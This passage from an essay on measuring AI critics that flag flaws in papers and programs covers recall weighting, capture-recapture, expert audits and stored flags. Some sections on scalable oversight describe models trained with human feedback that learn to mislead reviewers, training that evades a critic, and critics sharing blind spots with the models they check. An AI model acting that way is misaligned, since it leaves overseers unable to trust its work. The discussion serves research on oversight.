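In the example, each easy flaw gets a weight of 1/0.918, or about 1.09, and each hard flaw gets 1/0.095, or about 10.5. The 91.8 recorded easy flaws then have a total weight of 100, as do the 9.5 recorded hard ones. The critic catches easy flaws with a total weight of 90 and hard flaws with a total weight of 20, so its weighted recall is 110/200, or 55%, which is correct.

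The corrected score is much less stable than the original one. It depends heavily on about ten hard flaws, of which the critic catches two. Weighted recall would rise to 61% if the critic caught three and fall to 50% if it caught only one. The tester also needs the right discovery rates. Assuming that people find hard flaws at a rate of 0.04 per year instead of 0.02 would give a recall of 66%.

Past discovery delays can't reliably supply these rates, because the delays are known only for flaws that people eventually found. A systematic search is a better source. Aquarius and colleagues' search suggests that an image problem in their field had about a 5% chance of reaching the official record without their search, so each recorded case would get a weight of about 20. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes another method, which is to insert vulnerabilities into a program and measure how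 often its security testers find them, though planted flaws may not resemble real ones.

Weighting can't correct for flaws that people have no chance of discovering, because none of them are in the record and their weight would be one divided by zero. Suppose the papers contain another 100 flaws that nobody could recognise. The weighted recall stays at 55%, but the true recall is 37% if the critic catches none of them and 70% if it catches them all.

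### Estimating how many flaws nobody has found

Capture-recapture estimates the number of undiscovered flaws from the overlap between two searches. Biologists use it to count animals by tagging and releasing one catch, then checking what share of a second catch has tags. Klazar (2025) recounts in *Cardinalities in proofreading* that the mathematician George Pólya proposed the same method for errors in a text in the 1970s.

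Suppose a text contains *e* errors. One proofreader finds a share *p* of them and another finds a share *q*. Their lists contain about *a* = *pe* and *b* = *qe* errors. If the two work independently, about *c* = *pqe* errors are on both lists. Multiplying *a* by *b* and dividing by *c* leaves *e*:

**e ≈ ab ÷ c**

For example, if one critic finds 30 flaws in a program, another finds 24, and 12 of these are found by both, the estimated total is 30 × 24 ÷ 12, or 60. Together the critics have found 42 different flaws, so about 18 remain undiscovered.

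Klazar proves that the formula becomes reliable when a text contains many errors, but the proven bound is very conservative. If each proofreader catches half the errors, the theorem guarantees an estimate within 20% in at least 95% of cases only once the text has about 34,000 errors. The formula is usually much more accurate than this guarantee implies. With 100 errors, the standard deviation of the estimate is only about 10.

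Software companies can use the method by having one team search for vulnerabilities, leaving the ones it finds unfixed, and checking how many of those a second team also finds. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) states that inspections of software documents need at least four inspectors for a usable estimate.

The estimate's main weakness is its assumption that the searches are independent, which fails if some flaws are easier to find than others, even when the critics never influence each other. Suppose two critics search the collection of 100 easy and 100 hard flaws, and each catches 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. Each finds 110 flaws, and 85 of these are found by both (81 easy and four hard). The estimated total is 110 × 110 ÷ 85, or about 142. Together the critics have found 135 flaws, so a tester would conclude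 that about seven remain, when 65 do.

Capture-recapture assumes that reviewers miss errors independently, and language models clearly violate that assumption. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields and ran the reviewing system OpenAIReview on them with six different models. Each model caught between 33.0% and 71.6% of the errors. Together they caught 83.3%, but they would have caught more than 99% if they had missed errors independently. This gap could arise just because some errors are harder to find than others, even if the models are not especially similar. Either way, capture-recapture would underestimate the number of remaining errors.

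*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) provides separate evidence that models resemble each other. It measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. The rate was substantially higher for accurate models and for models from the same developer. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so part of this agreement may come from the questions. Still, a tester who wants two independent searches should be wary of using two leading models.

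Specialised critics cause the opposite error. On SPOT, for example, o3 found mostly mathematical errors and GPT-4.1 mostly duplicated figures. Their lists would hardly overlap, so *c* would be close to zero and the estimated total could be very large even if few flaws remained.

A less ambitious method estimates only how likely the next test is to reveal a new bug. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) compares bugs to species in ecology and bases the estimate on the number of bugs seen exactly once. If 50 bugs were each triggered by only one of 10,000 random inputs, the chance that the next input reveals a new bug is about 50/10,000, or 0.5%. But the estimate covers only bugs that the same kind of testing can reach.

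Software may not even have a fixed total number of flaws. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, uses the theory of computing to argue that the supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities may be practically unlimited. If so, a critic's recall over all vulnerabilities has no useful meaning. A tester could still estimate recall for a narrower group, such as memory errors in one version of a program.

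### From hard flaws to flaws that people cannot check

None of these methods covers mistakes that nobody could recognise even when shown them. Such mistakes matter more as AI systems produce work that their reviewers don't fully understand. Scalable oversight is research on how people can supervise AI in such cases. It often relies on AI critics, so researchers need some reason to trust the critics' flags where nobody can check them.

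A trend in the flaws that people can check might be one reason to trust the critic on flaws that they can't. A tester could group past flaws by discovery delay, or by how many experts read the work and missed them, and calculate the critic's recall for each group. For example, the critic might catch 80% of the flaws that one expert missed, 75% of those that ten missed and 70% of those that a hundred missed. Recall would then fall by only five points each time the number of experts grew tenfold. If this trend continued, the critic should also catch many flaws that every expert would miss.

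Some evidence suggests that recall can fall this gently. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tests critics on 357 errors of varying subtlety planted in astrophysics and machine-learning papers. The two best systems caught 61% to 81% of all errors, depending on the field, and the strongest systems caught 57% to 73% of the subtle ones. The *BMJ* experiment on human reviewers could provide a better scale, because more than 400 people examined each manuscript. A tester could plot a critic's recall against the share of reviewers who missed each planted error.

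The search for a trend also fits an established method in scalable oversight. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Samuel Bowman and colleagues gave people questions that they couldn't answer reliably but experts could. People who consulted an unreliable AI assistant did better than either the assistant alone or people without help. The researchers could measure this because they had the experts' answers, just as evaluators can use later discoveries to score a critic on old papers.

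A critic can also help people check some flaws that they can't find themselves. The false lemma in the invented network preprint went unnoticed for almost three years, but anyone can verify the two-triangle counterexample in a minute. If critics can often supply such evidence, we need to rely on the trend for fewer cases.

The time it takes to discover a flaw is a poor measure of how hard the flaw is to find. *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (2025) reports that journals generally retracted papers sooner if they had received a lot of attention in the news or on X. The median time to retraction also varies by publisher, from 41 days at IEEE to 1,568 days at PLoS. So a long delay may mean that few people read the paper or that the publisher was slow. The number of experts who missed the flaw is a better measure, but nobody knows that number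 for most papers.

A trend can also change direction. In the example with 100 easy and 100 hard flaws, the critic's recall depends on when people find the flaws.

| Year of discovery | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall on flaws found that year | 87% | 82% | 72% | 35% | 22% | 20% |

Recall falls slowly at first because most of the flaws found early are easy. It then drops quickly as the easy ones run out, and levels off at 20%, the critic's recall on hard flaws. A straight line through the first and fifth years would wrongly predict 54% in year 10 and zero by year 25, even though the critic and the flaws stay the same.

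Testers can look for this problem by fitting a curve to recall on flaws found within five years and checking whether it predicts recall on flaws found after ten or twenty. WithdrarXiv-Check could support this test because arXiv records the dates of submission and withdrawal, but SPOT's papers are too recent. Software has enough old vulnerabilities to test longer delays. If a curve repeatedly passed, testers could place some trust in its predictions for flaws slightly harder than those on record.

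The curve would deserve less trust for flaws that people can't check, because people verified every flaw on it. In the example, it levels off at 20% whether or not the papers contain another 100 flaws that nobody could recognise. A flaw that took 27 years to find may still be easy to understand once someone points it out, like many old software bugs. Other mistakes may be impossible for people to recognise, for example because they involve a concept that nobody has yet worked out. A critic that learned from human writing could miss these for the same reason, or it could catch them, since models and people have different weaknesses, and the recorded flaws can't show which is the case.

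The other objection is that old flaws are mostly honest mistakes, while future ones may be in work that a training process has optimised to pass review. Suppose a model produces 1,000 flawed answers and a critic catches 900 of them. If training rewards the model only for answers that the critic accepts, the model learns to produce more answers like the 100 that the critic missed. The critic's recall could then fall from 90% on the original flawed answers to close to zero on the trained model's flawed answers.

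Something similar happens with human reviewers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models to produce answers that people approved of. The models became better at convincing people but no better at the tasks, and people accepted wrong answers more often. The models' mistakes had become harder to notice, which a test on honest mistakes could not have predicted.

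The critic and the author may also share blind spots when both are language models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, even after allowing for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. It warns that people may rely more on AI oversight just as this happens. Tests on old papers and programs can't reveal these shared blind spots because people wrote most of that work, so a critic could do well on 20 years of human mistakes and still miss the mistakes of a model much like itself.

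Fraud provides a partial test of how well a critic finds flaws that someone tried to hide. A tester could compare the critic's recall on fraudulent papers with its recall on honest errors that took about as long to discover. But the record contains only detected fraud, and invented data may leave no trace in the paper. A more direct test is to train a model to hide flaws that the experimenters know about, then see whether a critic finds them. This would show how much recall falls when the author is trying to evade the critic, though only for flaws that the experimenters understand.

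## Real flaws that nobody has confirmed

In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes asking ChatGPT 5.6 Sol to check a 2023 mathematics paper that Castillo-Ramirez had co-written. The model correctly flagged that the proof of Theorem 17 misdescribes certain functions, a mistake a co-author had noticed a few months earlier. Mathematicians rarely correct such mistakes in public, so a tester who relied on published corrections would probably have marked this objection as false.

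Until that blog post appeared, the mistake was an unconfirmed flaw, meaning a real flaw that no accepted authority has publicly acknowledged. Every flag about such a flaw counts as a false alarm when precision is measured, which lowers the critic's score. The penalty grows as critics improve, because better critics find more flaws that earlier readers missed.

SPOT treats its labels as complete, so it counts any flag that doesn't match them as wrong. Son and colleagues defended this with their case studies, in which specialists accepted only one error that wasn't in the record. That is fair evidence that most of the unmatched flags in those case studies were wrong. But the specialists reviewed only two models from 2025 on a few papers, and a better critic's unmatched flags could be right much more often.

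A complete list of everything wrong with a paper is much harder to write than an answer key for questions that are supposed to have one right answer, and even those answer keys can contain many mistakes. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026), experts reviewed answers that graders had marked wrong on six physics benchmarks. Most had been marked wrong because the reference solution was wrong, the question was ambiguous or the grader had made a mistake. After the experts corrected or removed the faulty questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on one benchmark rose from 47.3% to 78.7%.

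### Unmatched flags that were right

A tester can also have people check the flags directly instead of relying on a record. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) did this for published AI papers. Their checker uses GPT-5 twice, first to list objective mistakes such as wrong formulas and miscalculations, and then to remove likely false alarms. They ran it on 2,500 papers from three leading machine-learning venues, and it flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of them. They then drew 60 papers at random from those with a potentially serious flag, reviewed all 316 flags on them, and judged 263 (83.2%) correct.

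One paper gave a dataset's size as 30 million pairs, when the true number is about 0.3 million. The checker couldn't search the web, so the correct size must have come from its training. In another case, a proof assumed that two graphs with the same overall output must have the same end nodes, which doesn't follow.

The reviewers were the study's own authors, who had built the checker and may have been inclined to accept its flags. They called only 86 of the 263 mistakes substantive, meaning that the mistake could change a result, alter its interpretation or confuse a typical reader. If only those count, precision falls from 83% to 27% (86 of 316). The 27% is fairer to compare with SPOT's figure, because SPOT's task was to find only errors that undermine a paper's validity.

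Castillo-Ramirez had even better results on a much smaller scale. Out of a few dozen published papers, AI flagged a mistake in five, and all five mistakes were real. Some of the five papers stated theorems that have counterexamples. But five flags are too few to establish high precision. A critic whose flags are right only 55% of the time would get five out of five about once in 20 tries (0.55⁵ = 0.05).

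Critics have also found mistakes in work that other AI systems had already checked. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) reports running OSVerify, a system that looks for mistakes in proofs, on 11 mathematics papers released by OpenAI. OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in every paper. OpenAI's own models had missed these mistakes, and human experts confirmed them. The papers' main conclusions still held after revision, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). A test that used the original papers as sound controls would have counted all 11 discoveries as false alarms. The result doesn't establish OSVerify's precision, because a critic can find one real mistake in every paper and also flag many things that aren't mistakes.

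How many flaws a critic finds also depends on what counts as a flaw. In the study that Gehrunger summarises for Proofs and Prompts, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol searched for counterexamples to the main theorems of 656 arXiv papers from January 2025 to July 2026. It reported one for 64% of the papers. In 28% of the papers, the author's meaning was clear and the theorem was false only as literally worded. Another 30% had an error with a simple repair, and only 6% had a major error, meaning that a central claim needed reworking. The model's reports went through a verification step, but Gehrunger doesn't say whether people or models did it.

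### The dispute over 872 astrophysics errors

In November 2026, Casey Handmer announced that an audit with Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers, most of them uncorrected. The announcement mentioned about 150,000 indexed papers and 50,000 audited ones. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) points out that most of the 50,000 received only a shallow screening for signs such as plagiarism, chatbot phrases and earlier retractions, which found very little. The 872 errors came from a closer check of 659 papers, the 200 most cited and 459 added later.

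Durrett, a computer scientist who works with astronomers, asked the astrophysicist Paul Torrey to look at a few entries about papers Torrey knew. The first was about a 2015 paper that simulates how the relation between a galaxy's mass and its heavy-element content changes over time. To compare such a simulation with real galaxies, astronomers have to estimate the amounts of heavy elements from the light they observe, and different conversion formulas, or calibrations, give different answers. The audit's allegation was that the simulation matched the observations only because the paper mixed calibrations from different periods of cosmic history.

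Torrey thought the paper's claim of a match was perhaps generous, but supported by evidence and not an error. The audit's proposed correction relied too heavily on a single calibration, which the field generally avoids because individual calibrations are uncertain. Torrey had no obvious motive to protect the paper, having co-written one of the studies that criticise its claim.

Durrett concludes that many of the 872 flagged errors are the AI's own mistakes, and that experts could spot them quickly. The examples are better evidence that experts could spot the mistakes than that there are many of them. Torrey chose entries about familiar papers, and a few hand-picked entries can't show what share of the 872 is wrong. The audit's headline figure can't show this either, because it counts flags rather than errors that specialists have confirmed. A specialist review of 100 randomly drawn entries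 would give a usable estimate.

*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* reports that three open-weight models flagged "clear errors" in most published articles, but a manual check of 30 articles found only two plausible cases. Bianchi and colleagues' checker also flagged nearly every paper, but most of its flags were right. The share of papers a critic flags therefore doesn't show whether its flags are reliable.

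These results probably differ largely because the critics raised different kinds of flags. Castillo-Ramirez notes that a claim such as "Lemma 3.2 fails for *n* = 2" takes a few minutes to verify if the critic shows why. Whether a simulation "matches" observations is partly a matter of judgment, and a critic without information about which calibrations astronomers trust will judge it badly. Models are also bad at telling serious errors from harmless ones. *K2-Horizon* explains that they tend to confuse important mathematical errors with typos, since either can involve just a couple of symbols.

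### Correcting the measured precision

A tester can estimate a critic's true precision by having experts check a random sample of the flags that don't match recorded flaws. Suppose a critic raises 10,000 flags on a collection of old papers, and 1,000 of them match recorded flaws. Measured precision is 10%. Experts check a random 100 of the other 9,000 flags and find that 44 describe real flaws. If the sample is representative, about 44% of the 9,000, or 3,960, are correct. Adding the 1,000 matches gives about 4,960 correct flags out of 10,000, for an estimated precision of 49.6%.

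In general, if a share *m* of all flags match the record and a share *q* of the remaining flags are real, then

**precision = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *q***

In the example, this is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.44, or about 0.50. The critic is right about half the time, compared with one time in ten if judged by the record alone.

The correction can change which critic looks better. Suppose 20% of a second critic's flags match the record, but only 10% of its other flags are real. Its measured precision is 20%, twice the first critic's, and its true precision is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.10, or 28%. An editor who chose by measured precision would pick the worse critic. This could easily happen if the second critic mainly repeats the kinds of objections people have made before.

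Only a sample of flags goes to the experts, so the estimate has a margin of error. For *n* audited flags, the 95% margin is approximately

**margin = 1.96 × (1 − *m*) × √(*q*(1 − *q*) ÷ *n*)**

With 100 audited flags, the margin of error is 1.96 × 0.90 × √(0.44 × 0.56 ÷ 100), or about 9 percentage points, so the true precision is probably between 41% and 58%. Halving the margin would take 400 flags. The formula assumes that the flags are independent. If many of them come from the same few papers, one misunderstanding by the critic can make several flags wrong at once, and the real margin is wider.

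Auditing more flags doesn't correct for the experts' mistakes. Suppose they accept 20% of wrong flags, perhaps because the explanations sound convincing, and reject 10% of right ones. If a share *q* of the audited flags are right, the experts accept a share of 0.90*q* + 0.20(1 − *q*). If they accept 44%, *q* is (0.44 − 0.20) ÷ 0.70, or 34%, and the critic's precision is 41% instead of 50%. A tester can measure the experts' error rates by mixing in flags already known to be right or wrong, without telling the experts which ones these are.

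Letting a critic decide which of its flags people need to check would save money, but it doesn't work yet, according to tests on economics papers in *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026). The best critic, OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol, caught 99% of the errors when each paper had a single error. But the critics' stated confidence was too poorly calibrated to show when a human check is unnecessary. An auditor who skipped the flags that a critic was sure about could therefore miss many of its mistakes.

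### Expert panels

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest audit of this kind. Forty-five scientists judged 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and from three AI reviewers, which received the manuscripts as they stood before review. A specialist in the paper's subfield decided whether each criticism was correct. If it was, the specialist also rated whether it mattered and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence.

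OpenAI's GPT-5.2 met all three standards with 60.0% of its criticisms, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated humans did, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported. Most of the incorrect ones occurred because the models didn't know which methods a subfield accepts, lost track of material in long papers and supplements, or exaggerated minor issues. Torrey's complaint about the galaxy calibration fits the first of these causes.

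The same study illustrates why human reviews would make a poor answer key. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms resembled nothing the human reviewers had raised, so a tester who treated the human reviews as complete would have marked all of these as false. Human reviewers would have scored badly too, since each made only 25.8% of the criticisms that another human reviewer of the same paper had made.

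The judging took 469 hours, or less than ten minutes per criticism on average. At that rate, auditing 100 flags would take about 16 hours. Ten minutes is often enough to see that a critic misread a table, but not to follow a long proof or find a fault in a large program, so a panel working at this speed may misjudge the flags that take longest to check. The 60% also isn't quite a precision figure for errors, because an expert could reasonably agree with a criticism even if every result in the paper is right. For example, one AI reviewer criticised a chemistry program for lacking a safeguard against numerical failure.

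Panels are also hard to recruit. The Black Spatula Project, which uses AI to look for errors in scientific papers, paid between 15 cents and a few dollars per paper for the analysis. About 10% of the errors it reported were false alarms. According to a news report quoted in lennxa's *ai checks papers for errors*, the project's founder, Steve Newman, said its greatest bottleneck was finding experts to check the reported errors.

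*Auditing AI peer reviewers* avoids this bottleneck by using models and software to judge the flags. The reviewing systems received copies of preprints with planted errors, as well as clean copies without them. The clean copies could still contain errors of their own, so the team couldn't count every flag on them as false. It sorted these flags into confirmed issues, false positives and ambiguous cases. A program repeated the calculation for each flag about numbers. Two models read the cited paper to check each flag about a citation, and a third broke ties. Three models from different companies voted on flags about general issues.

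Most systems had false-positive rates below 10%, and mathematical flags were the main source of false alarms. These rates probably understate how often a reader would meet a wrong flag. GPT-4.1 first picked out only the clear allegations from each review, so vague complaints were never judged. A module of Skepthical, one of the 12 systems tested, judged the mathematical flags, so it could miss its own mistakes. The team compared its pipeline with a human annotator on only one paper.

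A panel of models may not be able to judge a better critic. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes a proof that GPT-6 Pro had repaired after OSVerify found a major error in it. Three further reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong with the new version, but OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof. The models might well have recognised this error if someone had shown them OSVerify's report. But a tester who took their clean reviews as evidence that the proof was sound would have marked a correct report as false.

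### Authors as judges

Authors know their own papers best. Google offered its Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) to authors before the submission deadlines of two computer science conferences, STOC in November 2025 and ICML in January 2026. Jayaram and colleagues report that PAT reviewed more than 4,700 submissions. The reviews went only to the authors, some of whom answered a survey.

| Authors' answers | STOC (124 responses) | ICML (733 responses) |
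|---|---|---|
| Would use PAT again | 97% | 92.1% |
| Feedback mostly or entirely grounded in fact | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| PAT found substantive gaps in the theory | 11.6% | 35.4% |
| Ran new experiments because of the review | not given | 31% |

A gap counted as substantive if it was a significant error that took more than an hour to fix. One author had to add seven or eight pages after PAT found an "embarrassingly simple bug" that the team had overlooked for months. Referees rarely check every proof in a STOC submission, so Jayaram and colleagues think many of these errors would probably have gone unnoticed otherwise.

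Nearly all of the STOC respondents would use PAT again, though 44% of them did not find its feedback mostly grounded. Both can be true because an author can dismiss several wrong objections in a few minutes and still be glad of one that saves the paper. But we can't get the *q* in the precision formula from the survey, because respondents judged the review as a whole, and in a review they called mostly grounded, anywhere from a few to nearly half of the flags could be wrong. There was also at most one response for every five or six submissions, and authors who had found PAT useful may have been more likely to answer.

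Authors in these pilots had good reason to judge the flags honestly, because nobody else would see them and there was still time to fix the paper. After publication, an author who accepts a flag may have to retract, so a denial is weaker evidence that the flag is wrong, while an admission is strong evidence that it is right. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* reports that authors revised papers after OSVerify found mistakes in them, including some papers that leading journals had already published.

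Authors can also be wrong about their own work. If they missed a flaw because of a misconception, the same misconception may lead them to dismiss a correct flag. One of the most common problems that authors reported with PAT was that it called correct proofs wrong. The authors were probably right in most of these cases, but some of the proofs may have been wrong.

Authors also have limited time to check reported flaws. In November 2026, Newsroom America reported that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had temporarily stopped accepting error reports for his books, because readers with language models could produce them faster than he could check them. Knuth's readers may well have found real errors, but these will stay unconfirmed until someone has time to check them.

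### Storing flags and scoring them later

A tester who can't yet get verdicts on the critic's flags can store them and wait. For each paper, the tester keeps a file with the exact version that the critic read, the model and instructions used, the date, and every flag. The tester can also publish a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that would change if anyone edited it, so that others can later verify that the flags are as old as the tester claims. Every year, the tester compares the flags with new corrections, retractions and PubPeer discussions.

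Besides preventing leaks, this gives credit for some flags that would have counted as false on the first day. But many correct flags will never match anything in the official record. Suppose half of 1,000 stored flags are right, and only 5% of real flaws ever reach that record, as with the image problems that Aquarius and colleagues found. About 25 flags would eventually match, so the measured precision would be 2.5%.

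Dividing 2.5% by the 5% chance of reaching the record gives the correct 50%. But chance could easily make the number of matches 15 or 35, which would change the estimate to 30% or 70%. The tester would also need to know the 5% figure, which nobody knows for most fields. Stored flags are therefore better for comparing critics that read the same papers than for measuring one critic's precision. If one critic's flags match later corrections twice as often as another's, it is probably more precise, provided that both look for the same kinds of flaw.

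Castillo-Ramirez proposes a public record for each paper, showing which mistakes people have reported, whether anyone has confirmed them and whether the authors have fixed them. This would make stored flags much more useful, because a tester could see whether someone had examined a flag and rejected it. At present, a rejected flag and an unread one usually look the same, because neither leads to a correction.

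The tester also has to decide whether to send the flags to the authors. Doing so would bring verdicts sooner, but the resulting corrections would cover the flaws this critic found and not the ones it missed. A test based on those corrections would exaggerate its recall and put other critics at a disadvantage. Keeping the flags secret avoids this, but doctors might then go on relying on a clinical trial that the critic had flagged for a dangerous mistake. A sensible compromise is to report serious flags at once and record which corrections they led to.

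Future corrections will also depend increasingly on AI, because authors who run a critic before posting a paper remove flaws that would otherwise have entered the record years later. This may already be happening. In the study that Gehrunger summarises, the share of papers with a reported major error fell from 6% to 1.5% for papers posted in August and September 2026, and Gehrunger thinks it likely that some authors had already fixed what an AI check found. The 1.5% is only two of 137 papers, so the size of the drop is uncertain. If the practice spreads, more of the flaws left for people to discover will be ones that critics miss, so a critic's stored flags will match fewer of them.

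### Flags that no available expert can judge

Some audited flags will remain undecided. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* checked 30 articles and found two plausible cases, both too complex for the checker to be sure about. The other claims were easier to dismiss as wrong or minor, so excluding undecided flags would have removed the two that seemed most likely to matter.

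Suppose experts judge 100 unmatched flags and find that 44 are right and 36 are wrong, but can't decide on the other 20. If 10% of all flags match the record, overall precision is 50% if all the undecided flags are wrong and 68% if they are all right. Leaving out the undecided flags gives a precision of 44 ÷ 80, or 55%, for the unmatched flags and 60% overall. This assumes that undecided flags are right as often as the unmatched flags experts could judge, but there is no particular reason to believe that. The undecided flags could be deeper than the others, or too confused for anyone to understand.

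The tester can settle some of them by asking the critic for a counterexample, a calculation that a program can run, or a series of smaller claims that different experts can check. For a mathematical flag, the critic might write a proof that a computer can verify, in a language such as Lean, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the one in the paper. If some flags remain undecided, the tester can only report the range. In the example, the range is 18 points wide, about the same as the uncertainty from auditing only 100 flags, but auditing more flags would not narrow it.
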